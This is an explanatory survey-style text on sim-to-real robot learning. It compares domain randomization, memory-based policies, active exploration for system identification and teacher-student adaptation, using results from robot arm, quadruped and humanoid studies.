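*Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy that receives the hidden value with one that does not, a comparison Peng and colleagues left out. A real arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The team fixed a small metal weight near the top or bottom of the T, which moved the centre of mass and so changed how the block turned when pushed.

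| What the policy has to go on | Weight at the top (21 trials) | Weight at the bottom (24 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The true centre of mass | 90% | 96% |
| Nothing (ordinary domain randomization) | 24% | 79% |
| An estimate from recent motion | 14% | 79% |
| An estimate from photographs | 5% | 92% |
| Both estimates combined | 57% | 100% |

How much it helps the policy to know the block's centre of mass depends heavily on where the real value lies in the randomized range. In training, the centre of mass varied from 3.5 centimetres below the block's midpoint to 7.5 centimetres above it, so the middle of the range was 2 centimetres above the midpoint. The real centre of mass was 2.7 centimetres from that middle with the weight at the bottom of the block, and 4.1 centimetres from it with the weight at the top. A compromise suited to the middle would therefore fit the bottom-weighted block better.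 Wang and colleagues also suspect that the top-weighted block moves less predictably, but the informed policy still succeeded with it 90% of the time.

Estimating the centre of mass from recent motion did no better than ordinary randomization. Networks learned to predict it from the last ten steps, through a form of teacher-student training. The hand often loses contact with the block during pushing, and steps without contact contain no information about the block's mass. The estimate also starts near the middle of the range, so the first pushes go wrong and can leave the block in positions that were rare in training.

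The combined method starts from a guess by a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. It then combines this guess with the motion estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty. The model's guess for the top-weighted block was 4.0 centimetres, give or take 1.4, and the true value was 6.1. If the motion estimate is 6.0 with an uncertainty of 0.7, it counts four times as much as the guess, and the combined estimate is 5.6. When contact ends, the motion estimate becomes less certain and the guess regains weight.

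Better sensing can also make a policy's memory more useful. In *Beyond Binary*, Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to balance a ball on a plate without seeing it. All their policies were recurrent, and the critic received privileged information about the objects. The hand kept the ball on the plate for an average of 1.4 seconds when the policy's only input was joint angles, and 4.6 seconds when it also received the force and position of each fingertip contact. A human expert kept it on for 9.4 seconds. The team found that recurrence worked better than feeding in a stack of past observations, and that the memory came to distinguish heavy balls from light ones although the policy was never given their mass.

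A single observation can leave out what happened earlier in the task, as well as physical properties. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, built 15 tasks in which the robot has to count repetitions, recall an earlier state or track its own progress. Existing policies showed substantial limits, and adding memory improved their success. *Remember what you did?* (2026) uses the robot's past actions as memory and trains a module to compress them.

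Giving a policy a longer history as input does not reliably solve the problem. In *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026) trained policies to imitate a person who lifted a bar, noticed that it tilted, put it down and grasped it again nearer its centre of mass. The bars looked identical. In simulation, a policy that saw the last 0.2 seconds succeeded 86% of the time with centres of mass from the demonstrations and 22% of the time with new ones. When the window was extended to 1.5 seconds, the success rate stayed at 86% for centres of mass from the demonstrations but fell to 7% for new ones. One possible reason is that demonstrations cover only a few of the histories a robot can encounter, so a policy with more history as input has more accidental patterns to learn.

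The paper's own method represents each object by one learned number. A separate model uses that number to predict what the robot will observe next, and during the task the method adjusts the number until the predictions match the real observations. This raised success to 97% on familiar centres of mass, but only to 30% on new ones. On a real robot that had to place a soft pouch in a frame, success rose from 11 to 18 of 27 trials. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the number changed too slowly, so the arm tried to insert a pouch that was already hanging at an angle.

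## Balancing a rod and shooting a puck in one attempt

A policy with memory can work out friction while it pushes a puck, because it observes the result of one movement before choosing the next. It can't do this in tasks where the first action decides the outcome. In *ASID*, Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm two such tasks, setting down a rod so that it balances and shooting a puck into a target zone. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomization failed to balance the real rod in all nine attempts. Their method, ASID (Active Exploration for System Identification), has the robot push the rod around first to find out where its weight lies, and it succeeded in six of nine attempts.

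### One grasp for every rod

The rod is 30 centimetres long, and its weight sits towards the left end, in the middle or towards the right end. The arm picks the rod up and sets it on a narrow ledge. The rod stays level only if its centre of mass rests over the ledge, so the right place to grasp depends on where the weight is, which the policy cannot observe.

Memmel and colleagues trained the comparison policy in simulation over all possible mass distributions. The policy is rewarded for grasping left-heavy rods on the left and right-heavy rods on the right, but its observations are the same in both cases, so it has to choose one grasp point. They report that it always grasped the rod at the centre of the reference frame. This hedges between the two cases, because if the weight is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the centre has the smallest average squared distance from it.

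The table shows how many degrees the rod tilted after placement in simulation. In every row except the first, the robot touched the rod before the attempt.

| Method | Mass on the left | Mass in the middle | Mass on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 26.7 | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| Random movements, then estimation | 12.4 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| A 2019 method with learned exploration and a learned estimator | 13.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 |
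| ASID's exploration with a learned estimator | 17.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| ASID | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

A grasp at the rod's midpoint should work best when the mass is in the middle. The randomized policy instead did best on the right-heavy rod, so the centre of the reference frame may not have been the rod's midpoint. The project's web page, *Active Exploration for System Identification in Robotic Manipulation* (2024), says the policy settled on a random location. On either description, the policy used the same spot for every rod and balanced a rod only if the weight happened to be there. If the score depended only on whether the rod balanced, it may also have done little to favour the middle, just as the hit-or-miss reward favoured neither of the two puck tables.

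Touching the rod first was not enough when the robot moved at random. Estimation from random movements left an average tilt of 10.7 degrees across the three positions, compared with 13.6 for domain randomization and 0.2 for ASID. A poor estimate can be worse than none, because the robot then uses the wrong grasp. With the right-heavy rod, random movements led to a tilt of 15 degrees, while the fixed grasp happened to be nearly right.

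### Results on the real robot

For the second task, the team built a small shuffleboard table and poured wax on it to make it slippery. Each shot displaces some of the wax, so the friction changes slightly from one shot to the next. The policy chooses only how hard to strike the puck, which has to stop in a near zone or a far zone.

| Task | Domain randomization | ASID |
|---|---|---|
| Rod, mass on the left | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
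| Rod, mass in the middle | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Rod, mass on the right | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Puck, near zone | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Puck, far zone | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The samples are small, but the rod result is hard to attribute to luck. If the two methods were equally good, a split of six successes to none in ASID's favour would occur about once in 220 times. The puck result, 7 of 10 against 3 of 10, is much weaker evidence, since a gap at least that large in ASID's favour would occur by chance about once in 11 times. Memmel and colleagues suggest that the randomized policy succeeded three times because the real friction lay within its training range. Its other shots fell short or went too far.

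ASID's weakest result was on the rod with its mass in the middle, which it balanced once in three attempts. The team found that a centre of mass near the middle makes the recorded motion ambiguous, so the estimate is not accurate enough. Even with exploration, ASID hit the target only 28% of the time in a simulated golf task with unknown friction, compared with 9% for domain randomization.

The experiment compares a policy that can gather information with one that cannot, so it shows that the information was valuable, but not that a separate exploration phase is the best way to get it.

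### Exploring, estimating, retraining

ASID works in five steps:

1. The designer trains an exploration policy in the simulator. Its reward measures how much its movements reveal about the unknown properties, and does not depend on whether the rod balances.
2. The robot runs this policy once on the real object and records what happens.
3. A search program replays the same actions in the simulator with many candidate values for the mass distribution and the friction. It keeps the values whose simulated motion is closest to the recording.
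4. The designer trains a task policy in the simulator with those values.
5. The robot attempts the task.

After system identification in step 3, the task policy trains on one rod, for which a single grasp point is correct.

Memmel and colleagues also tried replacing the search in step 3 with a neural network that estimates the properties directly from the motion. This removed most of the benefit, as the table of tilts shows. The network did not generalize to motions missing from its training data, but the simulator's physics still applied to them.

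### Choosing an informative movement

The exploration policy needs a reward that is high when a movement reveals a lot. ASID uses *Fisher information*, a statistical measure of how strongly the probability of the observed data depends on an unknown parameter. For one parameter θ and a recorded movement τ with probability p(τ | θ), it is

I(θ) = E[(d/dθ log p(τ | θ))²]

where E is the average over the movements that can occur. If a small change in θ would make the recorded movement much more or less likely, the recording says a lot about θ. A result called the Cramér–Rao bound makes this precise: an estimate that is right on average cannot have a variance below 1/I(θ).

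The probability of a whole movement is difficult to work with, so Memmel and colleagues assume that the next state equals the simulator's prediction f plus random noise of variance σ². The formula then becomes

I(θ) = (1/σ²) · E[Σ (∂f/∂θ)²]

with the sum running over the time steps. The derivative ∂f/∂θ is the amount by which the predicted next state shifts when θ changes slightly. Many simulators cannot supply it, so the team runs the simulator with slightly different values of θ and compares the predictions. With several unknown parameters, I becomes a matrix, and the policy minimizes the trace of its inverse, which is the sum of the lowest possible variances.

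The sliding puck stops after a distance d = x/μ, so a small change in the friction μ shifts the stopping point by d/μ times that change. If the camera's reading of the stopping point is typically off by σ, the Fisher information is (d/(μσ))², and the typical error in the estimate of μ is at least μσ/d, or σ/d as a fraction of μ. A puck that doesn't move therefore gives no information about the friction. With a camera error of 1 centimetre, a shot that travels 40 centimetres can be used to estimate the friction to within about 2.5%, and a tap that moves the puck 10 centimetres only to within 10%.

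The robot can learn about the rod's centre of mass from how the rod turns when pushed. A push in line with the centre of mass slides the rod without turning it, and a push anywhere else turns it by an amount that depends on where the centre of mass is. The trained exploration policy pushed both sides of the rod, which turned it in both directions.

This reward also keeps the robot from exploring things that don't matter to the estimate. In one simulated test, the table held a red ball with unknown friction and three blue balls whose properties never changed. The policy trained on Fisher information went to the red ball, while an exploration method that seeks out unpredictable situations spent time on all four.

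### Why randomization does no harm during exploration

The Fisher information depends on the true value of θ, which the robot doesn't know yet. Memmel and colleagues therefore use domain randomization, drawing many values of θ in the simulator and training the exploration policy to be informative on average over all of them. So ASID randomizes the same variable whose randomization ruined the placement policy.

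Randomizing the position of the weight does no harm here because the task is to find the weight, not to balance the rod. Pushing both sides of the rod makes it turn wherever the weight is, so one behaviour works for the whole range. The weight's position is therefore close to a nuisance variable during exploration, though it is task-relevant for balancing. Memmel and colleagues give the example of a ball of unknown mass. Hitting it to a particular place requires the right force, but almost any contact will reveal the mass. The exploration policy can also be imprecise. According to the project's web page, it did not transfer perfectly to the real robot but still collected informative data.

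Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, for a class of problems whose dynamics have a simple underlying structure. They showed that exploration policies learned in a simulator can make real-world learning efficient where a task policy from the same simulator fails. This approach takes exponentially less real-world data than transferring the task policy directly.

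Exploration can still run into the original problem if the range is very wide. A push strong enough to move the heaviest object might knock the lightest off the table, so the exploration policy would also have to compromise. Unlike the one-shot placement policy, it can avoid this by starting gently and pushing harder if nothing moves.

### Learning which properties matter

ASID treats all the listed parameters as equally worth estimating. The idea of concentrating on those that affect the task goes back at least to *Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2020). Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Poke and Strike*, where a robot must strike a puck into a target beyond its reach. The puck has six unknown properties, including its mass, friction and centre of mass.

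They trained an informed policy that receives the true properties, then fed it wrong values for one property at a time and recorded how quickly its success rate fell as the error grew. Errors in the sliding friction and in the sideways position of the centre of mass lowered the success rate a lot, while errors in the static friction (the resistance to starting to move) lowered it less. From these results they calculated how accurately the robot has to know each property, and they rewarded the exploration policy for reaching that accuracy on all of them.

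Exploration combined with the informed policy hit the target in 90.1% of simulated trials. Requiring the same loose accuracy for every property reduced success to 47.3%, because the estimates of the important properties were too poor. Requiring the same strict accuracy for every property reduced it to 2.9%, because exploration almost never met the standard.

This study also included the comparison missing from ASID, between separate exploration and a policy with memory:

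| Training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization, memoryless | 25.4% |
| Domain randomization, with a recurrent network | 23.3% |
| Domain randomization, with a stack of past observations | 35.4% |
| Imitating the informed policy | 23.0% |
| Separate exploration, then the informed policy | 90.1% |

Memory helped little here, although it had helped Peng and colleagues' arm push a puck. Aoyama and colleagues observed that the policies with memory learned to push the puck a little before striking it. But the reward arrives only after the strike, which makes it hard for training to connect a good early push with a good result. Imitating the informed policy failed because that policy is given the randomized value and strikes without testing the puck first, so it provides no exploration to copy.

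*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects parameters by how much the robot's motion can reveal about them. The method computes the Fisher information matrix as the robot moves, keeps the parameters that the data can identify, and rewards only information about these that the remaining parameters cannot account for. For a simulated humanoid robot with 119 physical parameters, it kept 16, which accounted for 53% of the error in predicting the robot's motion.

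A real robot arm had to find the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick the one with the highest friction and balance the stack. A centre-of-mass error of 2 centimetres is enough to topple the stack. The robot estimated mass and inertia first, then friction. This method succeeded in 89% of trials, with six trials for each of three stacking orders. A version that ignored the influence of the discarded parameters succeeded in 17%, and one that tried to find all parameters at once succeeded in 8%. Some of the reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 18, so the exact counts are unclear.

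The two criteria can disagree. If a property matters a great deal to the task but has little effect on the motion, the criterion of Yu and colleagues could drop it. The sensitivity test of Aoyama and colleagues would keep it, and the robot would then have to find a movement that reveals it. A movement that yields more information in total may still not do so, because a vigorous movement can leave two parameters impossible to tell apart, as Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*.

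### Lifting, tilting and wiggling

Often a designer doesn't need an optimized movement. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of what robot learning can take from the brain, recommends lifting an object a few millimetres to estimate its load, tilting it to feel whether anything shifts inside, or pressing it gently to measure its stiffness.

*ForceHarness* (2026) includes a test very similar to the rod problem. A 0.8-kilogram bar has its centre of mass either in the middle or 4 centimetres to one side. The robot grasps the bar at its geometric centre and lifts it. If the centre of mass is off to one side, gravity produces a torque of 0.8 × 9.81 × 0.04 = 0.31 newton-metres, which a wrist sensor can detect. A simple script lifts the bar 10 centimetres, holds it for a second and classifies it as off-centre if the torque exceeds 0.12 newton-metres. Grasping at the centre failed as ASID's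 comparison policy, but it is a good way to find the centre of mass if the robot can measure the torque and act on it.

Mass is even easier to test. One task in *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, has the robot sort three identical-looking cubes by weight. They weigh 50, 100 and 200 grams. A wrong placement ends the attempt, so the robot has to lift every cube before placing any. General-purpose AI agents can already come up with such tests. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) describes an agent, Astra, that had to find the heaviest of three identical-looking mugs. It lifted each one, read forces of 8.6, 12.2 and 6.9 newtons from the sensor, and put the second mug in the bin.

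Ropes are harder because their behaviour depends on many properties. Jakobsson, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Wiggle and Go! System Identification for Zero-Shot Dynamic Rope Manipulation*, had a robot arm shake a rope briefly before flinging its tip at a target. A neural network trained on 9,000 simulated ropes estimated nine of the rope's properties from a video of the shake, and a search program then planned the throw in simulation. On the real robot, the tip missed by 3.55 centimetres on average, compared with 15.29 centimetres when the planner had no information about the rope. Several different shakes gave similar estimates, which is further evidence that an exploratory movement does not need to be tuned to the object.

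### What exploration costs

The first drawback is the time these methods take. In Aoyama and colleagues' work, exploration took less than 1.2 seconds on average, and the robot could strike immediately afterwards because its task policy accepts the estimated properties as inputs. ASID has to fit the simulator and train a new task policy for each object, so it is a poor choice for a robot that handles a different object every few seconds. Jakobsson and colleagues also plan each throw separately, using up to 1,500 simulated throws per rope and target. But they reuse the same shake for different tasks, while methods that improve by repeated attempts typically need 5 to 10 real throws for every new target.

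Exploration also changes the scene, because a test push moves the puck and, on the waxed table, shifts the wax that determines the friction. Aoyama and colleagues penalized exploration that pushed the puck out of the robot's workspace, and trained the task policy from varied starting positions so that it could handle the puck wherever it ended up.

The simulator limits how accurate the estimates can be. The rope network can't estimate above 0.12 kilograms per metre, the top of its training range, but one of the test objects was a steel chain of 0.52 kilograms per metre. On Aoyama and colleagues' real robot, exploration worked for pucks with three different frictions (8 hits in 9 shots) but failed when they moved the puck's centre of mass to one side. The simulated puck mostly spun in place, while the real one veered off course. The estimator's uncertainty stayed high in these trials, which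 at least indicated that the robot was not ready to strike.

Exploring is worthwhile when the benefit of the information outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. In the striking task, exploring raised the success rate from 25.4% to 90.1%. It would still be worthwhile if test pushes ruined some attempts, as long as they ruined fewer than 72% and a ruined attempt was no worse than a missed shot. Aoyama and colleagues also tried a task with a box of eggs near the edge of a table, where a ruined attempt is much worse than a missed shot.

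Some objects cannot be tested. *D-REX* (2026), a system that estimates an object's mass from a robot's pushes, does not try to learn further contact properties for objects too fragile to push. For such objects, the designer can look for evidence that requires no contact, such as a label, a measurement taken beforehand or a guess from a photograph. If there is none, the robot must use one compromise for all the objects.

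## Walking robots and hidden physical properties

A walking robot gets information about the ground with every step, so it can often infer hidden physical properties without a separate exploration phase. It also doesn't need to know all of them. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the four-legged Laikago robot without randomizing any physical property, and the policies worked on the real robot without adjustment. When they added randomization, the robot's top trotting speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

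### Walking without randomized physics

The Laikago policies are memoryless. A small neural network receives the body's height, orientation and velocity, the twelve joint angles and their rates of change, and the gait and speed an operator requested. It outputs a correction to each joint's target angle, which otherwise follows a rough version of the gait. A motor controller then multiplies the difference between the joint's target and actual angles by the joint's *stiffness*, 40 newton-metres per radian, and applies the resulting torque minus some damping.

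Xie and colleagues made one condition harder at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for 10 seconds. They ran five tests:

- extra weight on the body
- lower joint stiffness
- a longer delay, or *latency*, between measuring the robot's state and acting on it
- a steady sideways push lasting 5 seconds
- a slope, uphill or downhill

In simulation, the trotting robot tolerated, on average, an extra 9 kilograms and a delay of 17 milliseconds. The real robot tolerated 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds. These margins are much larger than the simulator's likely errors, because the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value and the real delay is typically under 4 milliseconds.

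An earlier team working with the same robot model had randomized the physics but still needed extra adaptation on the physical robot to make it walk. Xie and colleagues suspected two of that team's design choices, leaving the body's velocity out of the policy's input and making the joints more than five times as stiff. They trained new policies with each choice, with and without randomization. The randomized versions drew body-part masses from 0.8 to 1.2 times the default, rotational inertia from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default, joint stiffness up to 20 above or below the default, and latency from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

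The table shows the largest disturbance that each kind of policy survived in simulation, averaged over three trained policies. Diagonal pairs of legs swing together in a trot, and the two legs on the same side swing together in a pace.

| Policy | Extra weight | Latency | Push | Worked on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | yes |
| Pace, no body velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | no |
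| Pace, no body velocity, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | no |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | yes |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | no |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | no |

Randomization did not fix either failing design. In the pacing policies without body velocity, it raised the tolerated latency from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the robot's real latency was under 4. The payload they could carry fell from 18 to 9 kilograms, and the push they could withstand fell from 22 to 13 newtons. These figures vary considerably between training runs (the 9-kilogram payload has a standard deviation of 4), but the stiff trotting policies changed in the same directions.

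The pacing policies also became less tolerant of low joint stiffness, although the simulator had randomized it. Policies trained without randomization stayed balanced down to a stiffness of 24, but those trained with stiffness drawn from 20 to 60 needed at least 30, so they failed at values inside their training range. Training may have produced policies that do worse in episodes with weak joints in order to do better in the others, as the puck policy does when it commits to one table.

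The missing velocity measurement was a more serious problem than any of the randomized quantities. Without it, the pacing robot could not control its sideways motion and often fell. Xie and colleagues added sideways pushes during training, but the robot still fell. The policy had no memory from which to estimate the robot's velocity, so more varied training could not replace the measurement.

Randomizing latency alone did help. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated a 32-millisecond delay, in simulation and on the real robot, compared with 17 milliseconds for policies trained without randomization.

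### Needed variables and superfluous ranges

Latency is a task-relevant variable, because a robot acting on old measurements has to correct its errors more gently. Suppose a controller pushes an error x back towards zero at k times its size, using a measurement that is T seconds old:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

The error dies out only if k·T, the correction gain times the delay, is less than π/2. With a delay of 4 milliseconds, k can be as high as about 390 per second, but with 20 milliseconds it has to stay below about 80. A policy that must work at both delays without knowing which one it faces has to use the gentler correction. This may be why the policies that tolerated long delays were easier to push over.

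On the Laikago, however, at least four fifths of the latency range covered delays the robot did not have. Latency is a fixed property of the machine, so the designer can measure it. Xie and colleagues note that the Ghost Minitaur, another four-legged robot, had significant latency and did need randomization.

Body mass looks more like a nuisance variable in these tests. A policy trained without heavier bodies stayed balanced with 9 extra kilograms, so a 20% variation in mass did not require a different way of balancing. The tests recorded only whether the robot stayed up, not whether it moved at the requested speed, so mass might still matter for speed or energy use.

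The fall in top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues randomized several quantities together, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. None of their policies received the randomized values as inputs, so the slower trot could be the best compromise for a robot that doesn't know its own latency, or the result of a harder learning problem. Training a policy on the same ranges with those values as inputs would distinguish between these explanations.

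Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only parameters that matter. They accept that policies with memory need variation in training to learn to adapt, but note that this variation usually concerns the robot's surroundings rather than the robot itself. The Laikago's latency, for example, changes little from day to day, while the ground it walks on and the load it carries vary.

### Ground friction

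Xie and colleagues did not test friction, because they had not found it to be a significant issue for transfer in practice. That is plausible for a robot walking at about 1 metre per second on ordinary floors, but it would not hold on ice.

A foot slips when the horizontal force on it exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the vertical force. On level ground, a robot therefore can't brake harder than μg without sliding, and its shortest stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), the same formula as for the sliding puck. From 1.1 metres per second, the robot needs at least 6 centimetres to stop with rubber feet on concrete, where μ is about 1, and at least 62 centimetres on a surface where μ is 0.1.

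Friction is a nuisance variable if the robot walks so gently that its feet never need more grip than the slippery surface offers. It becomes task-relevant when the robot has to accelerate, turn or stop quickly. Braking at a rate that suits concrete then makes the robot slip on ice, where the safe rate uses only a tenth of the grip available on concrete. A policy with no memory and no information about friction must either fall sometimes or move cautiously everywhere.

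*Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025) describes a system that estimates the friction of the ground from ordinary colour images before a foot lands. A controller then uses the estimate to limit the forces at the feet. The team tested the system on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, crossing a whiteboard covered in cooking oil. The robot slipped and failed with a fixed friction value, but stayed upright with the estimates. The image serves the same purpose as the coloured mat in the puck example, so it helps only if surfaces that look alike have similar friction.

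### A teacher that sees friction and a student that infers it

Many walking policies have no camera and have to infer friction from how the legs move. The puck-pushing arm inferred friction using a recurrent memory trained only through the reward. *Teacher-student training* instead gives the hidden values, which are available in simulation, to a teacher policy that learns to walk in each condition. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from information that the real robot has.

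Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, applied a version of this idea to the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12 kilograms. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, works as follows:

1. In simulation, the teacher receives 17 numbers that describe the hidden conditions: the payload and its position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the height of the terrain. An encoder network compresses them to eight numbers, and a walking policy receives those eight along with the robot's present state. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
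2. A third network, the adaptation module, observes the last half second of the robot's states and actions and learns to predict the eight numbers. The simulator knows the right answers, so this is ordinary supervised learning.
3. While the module is learning, the simulated robot walks on the module's own estimates. If it walked on the true values, the module would see only smooth walking and would not learn to handle the stumbles that its errors cause.
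4. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the walking policy chooses an action 100 times a second. The walking policy itself is the same one that the teacher used.

The simulator randomizes friction between 0.05 and 4.5 and payload between 0 and 6 kilograms. It also resamples the conditions during an episode, about every 2.5 seconds on average. As with the puck-pushing arm, the policy learns to respond to these properties only because they vary in training.

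The encoder's eight numbers describe how the hidden conditions affect the way the robot should walk, so the module does not have to recover the friction coefficient or the payload. If a heavy load and weak motors both make the legs sag and require the same change of gait, the encoder can give them the same eight numbers.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that takes the recent history as input. It produced unnatural gaits and performed poorly in simulation. This fits the failures of recurrent policies in the puck-pushing comparison by Valassakis and colleagues, where the network had to learn what to remember from the reward alone. The adaptation module has an easier task because the simulator supplies the correct value of the quantity it has to estimate at every step.

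### Informed, adaptive and robust policies

Kumar and colleagues compared the approaches in simulation. They drew friction and payload from slightly wider ranges than in training and changed the conditions about once a second.

| What the walking policy has to go on | Success | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The true hidden conditions, through the encoder | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| The module's estimate of the eight numbers | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
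| Nothing, but trained to cope without it | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| An estimate of the 17 original values | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Nothing, though trained to expect the eight numbers | 52.1% | 1.15 m |

The informed policy succeeded 13.8 percentage points more often than the policy trained only to be robust. This gap estimates the value of information for a walker without memory. The adaptation module recovered 11.1 of those points, about four fifths, even though conditions could change before it had half a second of motion from which to estimate them. Each figure averages three training runs of 1,000 episodes, so these differences are much better established than those in most of the robot trials.

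The last row of the table shows that an informed policy deprived of its estimate at deployment did worse than the policy that had learned to walk without one. Estimating the 17 values explicitly also did worse than estimating nothing. Kumar and colleagues conclude that recovering the exact values is difficult and unnecessary.

With the module, the real A1 carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate. That load equals the robot's own weight and is twice the heaviest payload used in training. Without the module, the robot rarely fell, but it stopped moving forward when carrying more than 8 kilograms, a failure that counting only falls would have missed. These tests used about five trials per condition.

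The team also poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. In one recorded run it began to slip after about 2 seconds, the module's estimate changed, and the robot recovered its stride with somewhat higher torque at the knee. The estimate stayed at its new value while the surface remained slippery. With this method the robot can detect ice only by stepping on it, so it must be able to recover from the first slip.

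### What recent motion can and cannot reveal

Later researchers have simplified the training and questioned what the student should estimate. *KiVi* (2025) describes a move from two-stage teacher-student training to single-stage methods that perform comparably and learn to estimate the robot's velocity and future states from its history during policy training.

*Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) divides the methods into those that infer a hidden code, as Kumar and colleagues did, and those that output physical quantities. One of the latter estimates payload, the shift in the centre of mass and friction, and uses them to assess safety as well as to walk. Physical quantities are useful when something other than the walking policy needs them, such as a safety check for excessive load. The paper's own system falls between the two groups.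 It estimates the overall force on the robot in three directions, but not how much of it comes from a payload.

Having a history matters more than its length. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained policies to make a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, copy human movements while the simulator randomized foot friction and the torso's centre of mass. They tested the policies on 1,024 movements not used in training. Removing the policies' 10-step history, which covers a fifth of a second, raised errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base by 38% to 50% and other errors by 10% to 17%. Doubling the history to 20 steps brought no consistent improvement.

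That result doesn't show that the history revealed friction, because recent motion also helps the policy estimate its base's forward and sideways speed, which it can't measure directly. All the policies, including the one without history, completed every test movement without falling.

A student can copy its teacher only as far as its observations allow. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), a humanoid teacher succeeded in 86.8% of simulated attempts to imitate movements from computer-generated videos, while its student succeeded in 29.8%. The teacher received both the simulator's physical parameters and the robot's exact position in the room. An attempt succeeded only if the robot stayed within half a metre of its target position, and a student that senses only its own body gradually loses track of where it is. Much of the gap may therefore come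 from the student not knowing its position, rather than not knowing friction or mass.

The designer can also change the controller so that the hidden property matters less. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) separates the forces that support the body from the motion of the legs. Its controller adds torque to support a 10-kilogram payload, although training never randomized mass. The paper compares it with a policy trained on randomized mass changes of −1 to +3 kilograms. The controller resembles the robot arm that commands a height instead of a force.

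### Does randomization make humanoids too cautious?

Humanoid robots that jump and spin have little margin for a policy that compromises across physical conditions. Citing earlier work, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) write in *ASAP* that randomizing simulation parameters "can lead to overly conservative policies" and so hinder agile skills.

Their own method corrects the simulator instead. They first trained motion-copying policies for the Unitree G1 with basic randomization, ran them on the real robot and recorded its movements. They then trained a correction that changes the commands in the simulator to make the simulated robot move as the real one did, and continued training the policies in the corrected simulator. On a real kick, the average error in body position fell from 61 to 50 millimetres, and on the "Silencer", a basketball celebration that involves balancing on one leg, it fell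 from 159 to 112. The correction helped, but these results don't test the claim about caution because they compare a policy before and after the correction, not wide and narrow randomization.

Another of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. They continued training a policy with random noise added to its actions, a kind of randomization, and tested it in a different simulator. Moderate noise made the policy more accurate than no further training, but less accurate than the learned correction (an error of at least 150 millimetres with noise, against 126 with the correction). The learned correction was largest at the ankles and knees and differed between the left and right sides, a pattern that uniform noise can't represent. Because these mismatches belong to one particular robot, measuring them is better than training for every possible mismatch.

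However, measuring them involved jumps and kicks that overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints of the real robot.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomized policies can be agile. Its motion-copying policies use no history and were trained with random disturbances and randomized ground friction, joint calibration errors and torso centre of mass. With these policies, the real G1 turned two cartwheels in a row, sprinted, and jumped forward with a 360-degree spin. It also performed a footballer's jumping celebration, one of the movements in *ASAP*, five times in succession.

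Some of these ranges were wide. *PHUMA* (2025), which reused the scheme, lists static friction from 0.3 to 1.6, but joint stiffness only within 10% of the default. Liao and colleagues credit accurate modelling and "targeted randomization" for the small gap between simulation and reality. Their "memoryless" policy also observes its previous command and the current joint angles. Because the joints are fairly soft, the difference between the two carries information about the forces on the leg.

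More randomization than Liao and colleagues used can also help. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that a greater variety of randomization made motion-copying policies steadier on the real G1, including in a dance of more than two minutes. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found that applying random forces to the robot's hands during training changed four of its tracking errors by 5% or less. A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting for a robot that has to push and carry things.

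*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the width of the ranges, comparing three sets of randomization ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.201 with medium ones and 0.265 with wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed. Wide ranges were less accurate than medium ones, as Gao and colleagues would predict, but narrow ranges were the least accurate.

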